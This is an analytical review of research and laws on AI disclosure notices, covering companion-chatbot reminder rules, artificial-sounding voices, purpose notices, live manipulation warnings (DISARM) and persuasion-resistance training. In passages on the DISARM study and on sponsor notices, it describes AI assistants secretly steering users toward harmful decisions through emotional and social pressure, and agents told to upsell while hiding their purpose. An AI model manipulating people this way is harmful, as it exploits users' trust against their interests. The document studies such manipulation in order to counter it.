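In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared a talking face with plain text. They assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainable shopping with one of four on-screen speakers (a beluga whale, a simulated Greta Thunberg, a simulated Emma Watson or an unnamed woman), to talk about it with a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. The text chatbot had the same set of facts and the same plain, nameless character as the unnamed woman.

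Before and after the conversations, participants chose between two products in each of four categories, such as shampoo and snacks. The two products cost the same, but one had less packaging. People who had talked to the unnamed woman picked on average about 0.4 more of the low-packaging products than people who had used the text chatbot (95% interval 0.1 to 0.7), equivalent to 10 people in 100 switching on each choice. The text chatbot was no more effective than no conversation, and the effects of the four talking figures didn't differ significantly.

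The researchers told participants beforehand that the Thunberg and Watson figures were AI simulations that the two women had not endorsed. Nobody would mistake the whale for a person. The unnamed woman appeared as a stylised, slightly cartoonish picture, so most people probably recognised her as artificial too, though this is an inference from her appearance.

If this finding is right, a visible agent that speaks can influence choices that the same facts in a text chat do not, even when people know it's an AI. An AI notice would then leave most of that advantage in place. However, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of a notice, and the face, the voice or the act of speaking could be responsible for the difference.

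The influence was also narrow. Nobody bought anything, and the conversations made no difference to people's willingness to donate to a climate cause or to their support for climate policies. Political opinions may be harder to change than a choice between two equally priced shampoos. When 287 people came back about two months later, only those who had talked to the whale still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the control group, and some of them had repeated the conversation in between. The whale didn't significantly outperform the other three figures.

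Other comparisons don't show a general advantage for voices or faces. In Schanke and colleagues' investment game, participants trusted a written promise slightly more than the same promise in a standard computer voice. The women in Sartore and Signori's study knew that the digital clinician was an AI and were about as willing to act on its health messages as on a human's.

### Useless, or redundant in text

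One could conclude that AI notices don't protect people from persuasion. The UK trial found no effect, labels on written messages had none, and Frantzi and colleagues' participants changed their opinions after talking to an agent they knew was an AI. On this view, the law requires the wrong notice, and regulators who want to limit persuasion should require an intent notice instead.

Alternatively, the AI notice may have been redundant because people can tell from the text that they're talking to a chatbot. That would fully explain the UK result. People might still need the notice on a call, where about half of them may think they're talking to a person. But it would work there only if believing the speaker is human also made people easier to persuade. The direct evidence from conspiracy conversations suggests that it doesn't, at least when the persuader relies on evidence.

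The strongest evidence that a notice can matter in speech comes from the loan calls, where it cut purchases by about four-fifths. But buying isn't the same as changing an opinion, and customers who heard the notice also ended their calls sooner. The notice may have protected them by getting them off the phone, without making them better at resisting an argument they stayed to hear. Frantzi and colleagues' participants had agreed to a conversation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's had to stay for two rounds, so both studies would have missed most of that protection.

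The two explanations may each be right about different kinds of persuasion. An AI notice probably does little against an agent that persuades with facts, whether it types or speaks, but it could do more against one that relies on guilt or obligation, as a debt collector does. None of these studies tests this directly. An intent notice looks more promising against factual persuasion, but the evidence comes from one trial with a text chatbot.

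### A trial that could decide

Researchers could repeat the UK trial with a voice or video agent that many people take for human, alongside a text chatbot that uses the same arguments. For each agent, they would randomly assign people to get no notice, an AI notice, or both an AI notice and an intent notice. Participants could leave at any time, and the analysis would include those who left early.

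After measuring opinions, the researchers would ask everyone what they thought they had been talking to. The answers from the groups without a notice would show how many people the agent had fooled. Dividing the notice effect by the share who were fooled would show how much believing the speaker is human affects opinions, provided the notice corrected everyone who would otherwise have been fooled. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made the same kind of calculation to allow for people who had missed the intent notice.

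If many people took the voice for human and the AI notice still made no difference, the notice would not work against this kind of persuasion. If the notice reduced persuasion by the voice agent but not by the chatbot, it would merely have been redundant in text. If few people took the voice for human, the trial would not have tested the question, and the researchers would need a more convincing agent.

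Half the agents could rely on facts and half on a personal appeal, so that the study also covers emotional persuasion. Asking for opinions again a month later would show whether the notice has a lasting effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on opinions remained after a month.

The trial would need about 11,300 people. In the UK trial, people's final opinions varied by about 19 points (one standard deviation) after allowing for their starting views and the policy they discussed. With the same variation, an 80% chance of detecting a notice effect of 2.5 points requires about 940 people in each of two groups. Detecting a 2.5-point difference in that effect between voice and text requires about 1,900 people in each of four groups, or 7,500 in all, and the two groups with an intent notice bring the total to 11,300. If a trial with 1,900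 people per group found no notice effect, an equivalence test would probably rule out any effect larger than 2 points. A trial of this size is feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited nearly seven times as many people for their typed conversations, but live calls would cost more.

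## Companions and repeated reminders

A call about a load of freight lasts a minute or two, but people may talk to an AI companion, a chatbot that plays a friend, partner or confidant, for months. The companion may have a name and a voice, and may remember what they told it last week. For an AI notice to work on them, knowing that the companion is an AI must still matter to them after hundreds of conversations. Some lawmakers therefore require companions to repeat the notice. New York, California and China have set intervals for these reminders, but the European Commission's Guidelines have not.

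### Every three hours, or every two

New York's rule came first. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires operators of AI companions to tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, though this opening notice need not appear more than once a day. Operators must repeat the notice at least every three hours while the interaction continues, in speech or in writing. The rule protects adults as well as children. According to the law firm Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue.

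The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) also sets a three-hour interval, but only for users whom the operator knows to be minors. The message must say that the chatbot is not human and remind them to take a break. Adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

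China's rules cover services that imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, by text, image, audio or video. They exclude customer service, so the truck-sharing platform's chatbot would fall outside them. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, translates the full text. Providers must tell every user that they are dealing with an AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, providers must use a pop-up or something equally prominent to remind them that AI is generating the content. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must also remind the user to watch the time, but this message need not mention AI. Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), applies the two-hour reminder only to users who show dependence, but the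 translated article has no such limit.

| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets reminders | All users | Users the operator knows are minors | Dependent users (about AI); all users (about time) |
| When | Start of use each day, then every three hours | Every three hours | On signs of dependence (about AI); every two hours (about time) |
| Message | You are not talking to a human | Take a break; this is not a human | AI generates this content; watch the time |
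| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |

These intervals work better for long sessions than for frequent short ones. Someone in New York who talks to a companion for 25 minutes ten times a day spends more than four hours with it, but might get only the first notice of the day. Neither Section 1702 nor the California law defines how long a pause must be before an interaction stops "continuing". In California, operators need not give adults any notice if the companion would not mislead a reasonable person.

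New York lets operators give the reminder in writing even when the conversation is spoken, so someone talking through earphones with the phone in a pocket could miss it. A regulator might well decide that such a reminder isn't "clear and conspicuous".

Twelve US states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, and all twelve laws require an AI notice (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Only New York's, California's and Hawaii's were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Some require repeated or constant notices. Almost all of the twelve laws exempt chatbots that businesses use for purposes such as customer service, so they generally would not cover a bank's phone agent.

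### Attachment without a mistake

An AI notice contradicts the belief that a companion is a person, but few people who download a companion app believe that. Someone who is fond of a companion may believe that it has feelings for them, that it will answer at three in the morning, or that talking to it makes them feel better, and the notice contradicts none of these beliefs. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo says several studies have found that people who feel connected to chatbots already know the chatbots are not human and form strong attachments anyway.

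Attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their carers, suggests why. According to *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people become attached to a partner who seems safe and reliable. An AI companion is available at any hour at little or no cost, and users needn't worry about annoying it, which is less true of most friends. People can become attached to it for these qualities while knowing it is a machine, just as they love dogs without mistaking them for humans.

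Attachment is also different from dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* treats dependence as how heavily someone relies on the conversations to cope with distress and whether they can still control how much they use them. Two people who each talk to a companion for an hour a day may therefore differ greatly in how dependent they are. Still, attachment and dependence often occur together. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 users of the companion chatbot Replika, in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The researchers recruited participants from social media groups about companions, so these users were probably more enthusiastic than most.

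A companion can still encourage a false belief, usually that it has feelings. Some companions seem to need the user's daily visit, which can make people feel obliged to come back. Telling those users that the companion is an AI doesn't directly contradict that belief, because they may think an AI can miss them. Campos-Castillo writes that New York's reminder also tells users the companion can't feel human emotion, but Section 1702 doesn't require that.

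Lawmakers have started to regulate the behaviour that encourages attachment, at least for children. A New York law signed on 28 October 2026 and taking effect on 1 January 2027 bars chatbots from pretending to be human to minors, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. As Brinsa (2026) reads it, in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, the law also restricts replies suggesting that the system has human emotions. It limits the use of anything personal that a child told the chatbot more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. The law may stop the chatbot from using what it knows to warn the child.

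According to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026), California's governor signed time limits for minors in September 2026. China bans virtual partners and relatives for minors. Caixin Global's *China’s First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026) reports that China's rules led Alibaba and ByteDance to disable persona features in their chatbots.

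### A kind reply with a label on it

People value a kind reply less when they know it came from a machine. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a difficult situation they were facing and then read a reply written by either an AI or a person. The researchers separately varied whether the label named an AI or a human as the author. People felt more heard after reading replies written by the AI than replies written by a human, but they felt less heard when the label named an AI.

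In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of drop across nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote the replies, but people rated them as more empathic and supportive when told a human had written them. The gap came mostly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. So labeling a companion as an AI should reduce its perceived empathy more if it tells a grieving user "my heart aches for you" than if it shows it has understood what happened.

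Both teams compared people who thought a human had written to them with people who thought an AI had, so their results don't show that a reminder every three hours would make a companion's replies less comforting. A companion user who has known for months that it is an AI is already in the same position as the second group. A reminder could still have an effect if the user had stopped thinking about the fact, much as the words "I am a chatbot" lowered trust among customers in De Cicco and colleagues' study who already knew. Both teams also used written replies. A voice can express shared feeling through its tone, and we can't tell from these studies whether a label would reduce the comfort of a spoken reply more or less than that of a written one.

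### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer, asking 981 participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups of about 109, which combined three ways of chatting (typing, talking to a neutral voice or talking to a more expressive one) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked).

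People who talked to ChatGPT were less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but tended to be less dependent than those who could discuss anything. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialized less with other people.

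The heavy-use results are weaker evidence than the comparison between voice and text, because the researchers randomised whether people used voice or text but not how long they used it. Lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall. It does support the point about attachment, because everyone knew they were using ChatGPT, so any dependence that developed didn't come from mistaking it for a human.

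OpenAI, which worked on the research with the MIT Media Lab, reported that people showed more emotional cues when typing than when speaking. Emotional language is an imperfect measure of self-disclosure, since someone can calmly reveal a diagnosis or complain bitterly about the weather. Still, the result provides no evidence that a lifelike voice leads people to disclose more when they know they are talking to an AI.

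*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another trial, which found that a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with a control group. Participants who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on how they got on with other people. Four weeks after the study ended, word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

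We can't learn much from either trial about relationships that last for years. A participant in Fang and colleagues' trial who did only the required five minutes a day talked to ChatGPT for 2 hours and 20 minutes over the four weeks, which would be too short to trigger a three-hour reminder even in one sitting. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, reports that large and long-term studies are rare. It suggests that outcomes depend on whether people use a chatbot for tasks or for emotional support, and on how vulnerable those people are.

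### The twenty-eighth notice

People respond less and less to a signal that is repeated without consequences, which psychologists call habituation. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of users take in the first daily notice and that this share falls by a tenth of its value each day. About 48% would take in the notice on day 7, and 5% on day 28. Any steady decline eventually brings the share close to zero if the message never changes.

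Most users who stop reading the notice still remember what it told them, so ignoring it hardly matters. It matters for people who can forget they are talking to an AI, such as young children or people with a cognitive impairment, like the man who set out to meet Billie. The notice has to work when they are confused, and by then they may have been ignoring it for weeks. China's pop-up might hold people's attention better, because it appears only when a user shows signs of dependence. But the provider has to detect those signs, and it may profit from the heavy use that produces them.

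Heyselaar suggested that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. If so, a voice companion might lose some of its appeal as the reminders lose their effect. Memory makes this less likely, because a companion that asks how yesterday's exam went has something new to talk about each day, while the reminder stays the same.

### Whether a reminder can hurt

In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and Campos-Castillo published an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* arguing that reminders may do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains that people often confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't judge them. Confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder could increase the attachment it is meant to reduce. Some users also find comfort in a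 companion but are sad that it isn't real. For a person with nobody else to confide in, repeated reminders that the chatbot isn't human could make them feel more alone. In the most extreme cases, the researchers fear that a reminder could lead a user to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They cite one young person who died, whose final message expressed that wish.

The argument that reminders increase confiding is hard to reconcile with the argument that they do nothing because users already know. Someone who knows that the companion isn't human already feels free from judgement. A reminder can add to that feeling only by bringing the fact back to mind, which might loosen the attachment instead. The argument that reminders cause distress is compatible with users already knowing, because a known fact can still hurt when someone brings it up. For example, most people know that a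 dead parent isn't coming back, but they wouldn't want an app to tell them so every three hours.

Defenders of the laws could answer that some users don't know, or know only some of the time, that they are talking to an AI, and that reminders can help them. They could add that a reminder interrupts a long session even if its wording has become stale. California also requires operators to tell minors to take a break. The evidence that reminders cause harm is no stronger than the evidence that they help. A young person's final message about wanting to join a chatbot doesn't show that a reminder caused the wish. Campos-Castillo says there is no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment, and she and Laestadius call for research into how to word and time them.

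Laestadius and Campos-Castillo disagree with China's regulators most clearly about who should get reminders. China sends its AI pop-up to users who show signs of dependence. These users have the most to gain if reminders work, but if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, many of them are the isolated people whom a reminder could hurt most. Reminding everyone doesn't avoid this problem, because the reminders still reach those users.

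Better timing might ease the conflict. Laestadius wants researchers to find out when companions should pause reminders, and she and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations. New York's and California's rules have no exception for users in distress, but both require a reminder *at least* every three hours, so an operator can send one early. If the conversation turns to a film after two and a half hours, the companion could give the reminder then and restart the three-hour count, instead of interrupting half an hour later, when the user may be talking about a death in the family.

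An ordinary experiment could show whether reminders reduce average dependence, but not whether they are safe for the most vulnerable users. Suppose researchers ran a trial the size of Fang and colleagues' and gave reminders to half the participants, about 490 people. Even if none of them came to serious harm, the true risk could be as high as about 0.6% (using the standard rule of thumb, three divided by the number of people), or 6,000 in a million users.

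Regulators would have to look for harm that rare in the companies' own records. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and to describe their protocols for dealing with suicidal users. But the number of referrals is an annual total, so it won't show whether a reminder appeared shortly before a referral.

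## Changing the voice, the face or the wording of the notice

Reminders repeat what many people already know. Lawmakers and companies could instead change how an agent sounds or looks, add information to the notice, warn people while an agent is manipulating them, or train them to resist.

### A voice that always sounds artificial

Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, proposed that every talking AI should put its voice through a ring modulator, the effect that gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their voices in the 1960s. It multiplies the sound of the voice by a steady, low-pitched wave. One way to write the effect, with the original voice mixed in, is

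output = voice × (1 + d × sin(2πft))

where f is the frequency of the wave and d is its strength. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a frequency between 30 and 80 Hz and a strength of at least 20%. At 30 Hz and 20%, the voice swells and fades 30 times a second, between 80 and 120% of its normal amplitude. That is too fast for people to hear separate pulses, so they hear a rough, metallic edge instead. Multiplying a tone by the wave adds a new tone on either side of it. A voice pitched at 200 Hz has overtones at 400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on, and the modulator adds tones at 170 and 230 Hz, 370 and 430 Hz, and so on, which don't fit the pattern of a human voice.

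Schneier and Raghavan produced their samples with a 50-line script. The effect works in real time, in any language, and on clips as short as a second. Someone who missed the opening sentence, or took the phone from a spouse, would still hear it. It can't scroll off the screen as the notice above Big sis Billie's messages did. The effect also makes the notice easier to believe, because the voice no longer sounds human.

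A sound built into the voice may also suit people who don't see a badge. In *Signals of Provenance* (2025), a study of how sighted and blind people deal with AI labels, participants recommended putting the marker inside the content. One sighted participant disliked audio labels because they would make a video longer, but modulating the voice adds no time.

But listeners have to know what the sound means. Schneier and Raghavan expect people to "catch on quickly" because films and television have long used the effect for robots. They offer audio samples but no experiment. Several commenters on Schneier's blog said the samples sounded like a bad connection or over-compressed audio. Callers could easily make the same mistake, so the voice would still need a spoken notice to explain it.

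One of the readers called such voices grating, another found the samples painful through headphones, and a third, whose hearing is slightly impaired, found the strongest sample almost too garbled to follow. Schneier and Raghavan say that the effect doesn't make speech harder to understand. A few blog comments can't disprove that, but someone should test the effect on people with hearing loss before any law requires it. They are among the people most likely to miss a spoken notice, so the effect could help them the most, but it could also cause them the most difficulty.

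A flat, dull voice, which some readers would prefer, would not reliably identify an AI, because some humans also speak that way. In the scam-call experiment, Bhatti and colleagues found that listeners took monotone speech for AI whether or not it was, so they misjudged several human recordings.

### People who speak through a machine

Some people who can't speak use a device that speaks for them. Tobias Weinberg lost his speech at fifteen, while growing up in Argentina, and the only Spanish voices he could get sounded Mexican or European. In *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026), he describes his happiness at hearing an AI-generated voice that reflected his Argentine background, after more than ten years with voices that sounded nothing like him. He now gives talks with it. The team also surveyed 53 users of such devices and interviewed six, and concluded that whether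 a voice fits depends on belonging and recognising oneself, as well as on accent.

Schneier and Raghavan propose the effect for "talking AIs and robots", which should exclude Weinberg. But they want companies that provide voice synthesis "in any form" to add it, and a service that turns text into speech can't easily tell whether a chatbot or a person wrote the text. Applying the rule to such services would make Weinberg sound like a robot. The company could exempt him, but it would then have to screen requests for exemptions, including some from scammers.

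AssistiveWare's *Let's Look Before We Leap* (2025) points out that people who use speech devices already face the assumption that their words are not their own. Adding a robotic effect to their voices would also encourage that assumption. Not all of them want a natural voice, so the objection is to imposing an artificial one.

A better rule would depend on who chooses the words. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act already works roughly this way, because it applies when people interact directly with an AI system, whereas someone talking to Weinberg is interacting with a person.

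### Who would adopt the artificial voice

EU law gives companies little reason to make their AI systems sound robotic. The European Commission (2026) generally expects a notice from any system open to the public, however robotic it sounds, so an insurer that replaced its phone agent's pleasant voice with a buzzing one would still have to give the spoken notice.

Schneier and Raghavan admit that scammers won't comply, but they think most AI speech will come from large companies' services. One reader replied that the rule would protect people only from honest companies and leave them more exposed to criminals. This could well happen if people came to treat an unaltered voice as proof of a human. Spoken notices carry the same risk, but it would probably be greater with a sound that people heard throughout every legitimate AI call.

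Even if everyone understood what the sound meant, it might not change what people do. In the experiment on diagnosing symptoms, people followed advice given in a flat, artificial voice about as often as advice given in an expressive one. An artificial voice would mainly stop people mistaking a machine for a human.

### Fewer humanlike cues

A milder rule would leave the voice clear and forbid particular humanlike cues. It might allow only cartoon-like faces and ban human names, scripted hesitations and claims to have feelings.

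The case for a ban is strongest for scripted hesitations. Listeners tend to take slips and pauses as signs of a human, which Bhatti and colleagues call the "imperfection heuristic," and a scripted "uh" exploits that habit. Companies would resist a ban because scripted hesitations make money. Filler words alone raised truck drivers' interest in loads by almost 20 points.

People tend to trust and follow a voice assistant's recommendations more when it has a human name, according to a research review in *The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions* (Markus, Baumann and colleagues, 2025).

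A company may lose little by giving up a realistic face. Among people told that the dental video's presenter was AI-generated, those who saw the cartoon avatar were about as willing to follow the instructions as those who saw the photorealistic one. EU law also doesn't require a deepfake label on a face that nobody would take for a real person, so companies already have a small reason to choose one. But a slightly cartoonish woman still influenced which products people picked in the shopping experiment, so a less realistic face doesn't make an agent harmless.

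Claims to have feelings matter most when AI companions make them. New York will restrict these claims for minors from January 2027. Banning them for adults might take away little of value, because people appreciate replies that express shared feeling, in particular, much less once they know an AI wrote them.

There are also reasons to keep humanlike design. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, disagree with researchers who want to minimise people's tendency to see AI as human. They treat humanlike features as a hazard, something that can lead to harm and that a company should manage like any other risk. They note that seeing a system as human can make interactions easier and even help people calibrate their trust, and that preferences for humanlikeness vary between cultures. All four authors work at Google, which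 sells such systems, but that alone doesn't make their argument wrong.

Díaz and colleagues also distinguish humanlike design from the viewer's perception of human qualities. People see happy or sad faces in car headlights that nobody designed to have an expression. A law that forbids giving an AI a name or a sigh can't stop people from feeling that someone is there.

The right limit may depend on the task. Markus and colleagues cite research in which people preferred synthetic voices for practical tasks, because they associated those voices with competence, but found human-sounding voices more appropriate for emotional conversations. If so, a bank could adopt a more synthetic voice without annoying its customers, but users of an AI companion would miss the human-sounding one.

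One could also distinguish cues by what they lead people to believe, which EU law doesn't do. A rising tone at the end of a question helps the listener understand the sentence, while a scripted "let me think, uh…" falsely suggests a person searching for words. Banning only the cues that create false beliefs would keep most of the benefits that Díaz and colleagues describe, though regulators would have to judge many borderline cases.

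### A notice that gives the sponsor and the purpose

A fuller notice could disclose who is behind the agent, what they want from the listener, and what instructions they gave it. In the UK trial, an intent notice of this kind roughly halved a text chatbot's influence on people's opinions.

The European Commission's Guidelines already require an agent to say whom it is acting for, but not what that person or company wants it to achieve.

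A fuller notice takes longer to say. "This is an AI calling for Northgate Insurance, and I'm set up to persuade you to upgrade" is 17 words long, or about seven seconds at an ordinary speaking pace. Some people would hang up before the end, which might be what they want, but Northgate wants them to stay on the line.

Disclosure can also backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's bias felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. The same pressure could arise on a phone call with an AI, where refusing means saying aloud to a friendly-sounding speaker that you don't believe it.

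The hardest problem is checking that the notice is accurate. The researchers in the UK trial could quote the chatbot's instructions accurately because they had written them. A company, however, could tell its agent to push the most expensive policy while telling customers that the agent "helps you compare plans".

The sponsor's identity is the easiest part to verify. The European Commission suggests that agents could prove who they are with electronic certificates held in the EU's digital identity wallets, which can also record what an agent is authorized to do. The person called could then confirm that the call came from Northgate, but a certificate wouldn't show that Northgate wanted the agent to upsell.

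Regulators could inspect the agent's instructions, but these would not reveal a slant acquired only in training. They could also test its behaviour directly, though a single call would not be enough. Suppose testers call the agent as 100 different customers, the expensive policy is right for 30 of them, and the agent recommends it to 70. Random variation in 100 calls is typically about five points, so a gap of 40 would be strong evidence that the agent favours the expensive policy, regardless of what is written in its notice.

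Lying about a chatbot's purpose would probably break EU consumer law, which bans misleading commercial practices. But that law covers businesses selling to consumers, so it generally wouldn't apply to a political campaign whose chatbot misstated its purpose. A duty to disclose purpose would therefore need its own penalty for false statements.

### Warnings while the manipulation happens

A notice at the start can't show people which of the agent's later sentences to distrust. Smith and colleagues built an interface called DISARM that points them out during a typed conversation. After the chatbot's third reply, a message in the middle of the screen warns that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appears under each reply that uses an emotional, cognitive or social pressure tactic. Clicking the reply highlights the phrase that uses the tactic, names the tactic and explains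 the hidden aim it may serve. A summary modelled on a nutrition label counts the tactics used so far.

Smith and colleagues tested DISARM on 488 Americans, who chose a topic and asked an AI assistant for advice. In every conversation, the assistant secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. About half had DISARM and the rest had an ordinary chat window.

Without the warnings, people moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the assistant was promoting. With them, they moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. The 95% interval for the difference is about 8 to 16 points, so the effect is large. The 15-point shift happened even though everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

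The warnings also lowered trust in the assistant. On a seven-point scale, people who saw them rated its good intentions at 3.5, compared with 5.0 among people who did not. They rated it much less ethical and reliable, but their ratings of its ability fell less. Their stated intention to act on its advice also fell less than their ratings of its ethics.

By the end of the study, trust in AI assistants in general had fallen in both groups. The researchers had already told everyone about the hidden aim, so we can't tell how much the warnings alone would have damaged trust in honest systems.

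People who had seen no warnings rated the advice much lower after the researchers revealed the hidden aim, but still more favourably than people who had been warned during the chat. A report sent after a call could therefore help someone who still has time to cancel, though it would probably do less than a warning during the call.

### Who detects the manipulation

DISARM had an advantage no real product would have, because before each reply the assistant wrote down the tactic and hidden aim it would use, and the tags came from that plan. Smith and colleagues first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49). An AI classifier barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11).

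Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms if manipulation were rare. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 replies are manipulative, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 40 manipulative replies and 95 honest ones, so about 70% of its warnings would be wrong. The experiment can't show how people would respond to these false alarms, because every assistant in it was manipulative. Warnings might help people reject only bad advice, which would be calibrated trust, or might make them reject whatever a flagged assistant tells them.

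The company running the agent could supply the plan, as in the experiment, but a company that knows its agent is manipulating people should stop the manipulation rather than label it. Some of this manipulation is illegal in the EU. Smith and colleagues suggest using the same internal signals to block a manipulative reply before it reaches the user. They also worry that warnings could make people wrongly believe it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system, and they want interfaces to help users leave.

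DISARM depends on a screen. On a video call, a tag could appear beside the face. On a phone call, a second voice or a tone would have to interrupt the conversation, and the listener couldn't go back to the flagged phrase. Even on a screen, too much information puts people off. In a pilot with 12 volunteers, most ignored a panel that tracked every tactic. They also had little reason to open the warnings when the manipulation was already obvious.

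### Training people to resist

People can also prepare before they meet a persuasive agent. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player guesses the next word of a text, imitates model answers, then learns to choose whichever of two answers earns a higher reward. Examples in the game show how such training can produce stereotypes, emotional appeals and messages tailored to the reader.

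In December 2025, 274 Americans either played the game or watched a video on the history of AI. Each then chatted by text with one of three agents. One agent asked for a donation to Save the Children, another asked for money without giving a cause, and the third recommended hotels while promoting some of them. Fan and colleagues counted people as persuaded if they paid or chose a promoted hotel.

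The game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the number of people persuaded falls by less than 42%. If 50 in 100 untrained people were persuaded (an invented figure), about 37 in 100 trained people would be. The 95% interval runs from a 66% reduction in the odds to a 1% reduction, or from about 25 to just under 50 people in 100 in this example, so the true effect could be large or almost nothing.

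It is also unclear whether people learned to resist the right requests. A smaller share of trained people gave in across all three scenarios, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues point out that trained people who did pay gave more to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 against $61). But few people paid, and those who did may differ between the groups. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount after the game as after the video, so a loss of trust doesn't explain why players resisted better. Everyone met the agent shortly after the training, so we don't know how long the benefit lasts.

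Markus and colleagues used two online modules to teach students about voice assistants such as Alexa. Each took about 25 minutes, including questionnaires. The first, taken by 36 students, explained why people treat technology as human. The second, taken by 34 others, taught them to spot and counter persuasion tactics. After each module, students' trust in voice assistants fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Their willingness to reveal personal information fell by 0.2 points after the first module and hardly at all after the second.

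The first module also made students less confident that they could avoid an assistant's influence. Markus and colleagues see this as useful realism, but it could also discourage people from trying. The second module made students more confident that they could recognise persuasion, but not that they could resist it.

These results are weak evidence that the modules work. The study had no comparison group, and students who have just read that voice assistants exploit trust may report less trust because they know it is the expected answer. Nobody talked to a voice assistant during the study.

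Training a million people for 25 minutes each would also take more than 400,000 hours, and those who volunteered would probably not be the ones who most needed it. The AI Act's literacy duty doesn't fill this gap, because it covers staff and others who operate AI systems for a company, not the people the company's agents call.

### The options compared

The table compares the options on each of the five links in the chain, from becoming aware of the notice to still having it in mind when it matters.

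| Option | Links it could strengthen | Tested with a voice or face? | Does EU law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial-sounding voice | Noticing, believing, lasting | Ring modulator untested; a flat voice didn't clearly change whether people followed advice | No, and it wouldn't replace the spoken notice |
| Fewer humanlike cues | Believing | Partly: hesitations and cartoon faces | No |
| Sponsor and purpose in the notice | Trust in the right direction | No, text only | Sponsor: yes, for AI agents acting for someone. Purpose: no |
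| Warnings during the conversation | Trust in the right direction, lasting | No, text only | No |
| Training | Understanding, trust in the right direction | No: text agents, or questionnaires about voice assistants | Only for those who operate the systems |

The options that act on trust have the best evidence of changing what people believe or do, but all of it comes from typed conversations. There is hardly any evidence that changing the voice or face improves behaviour.

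Most of the options also need the caller's cooperation. Companies have to install the modulator, drop the human name or admit the purpose, and live warnings currently work only if the agent reveals its own plan. A scammer using a cloned voice will do none of these things. Training could still help the person who answers that call, but neither team tested this.
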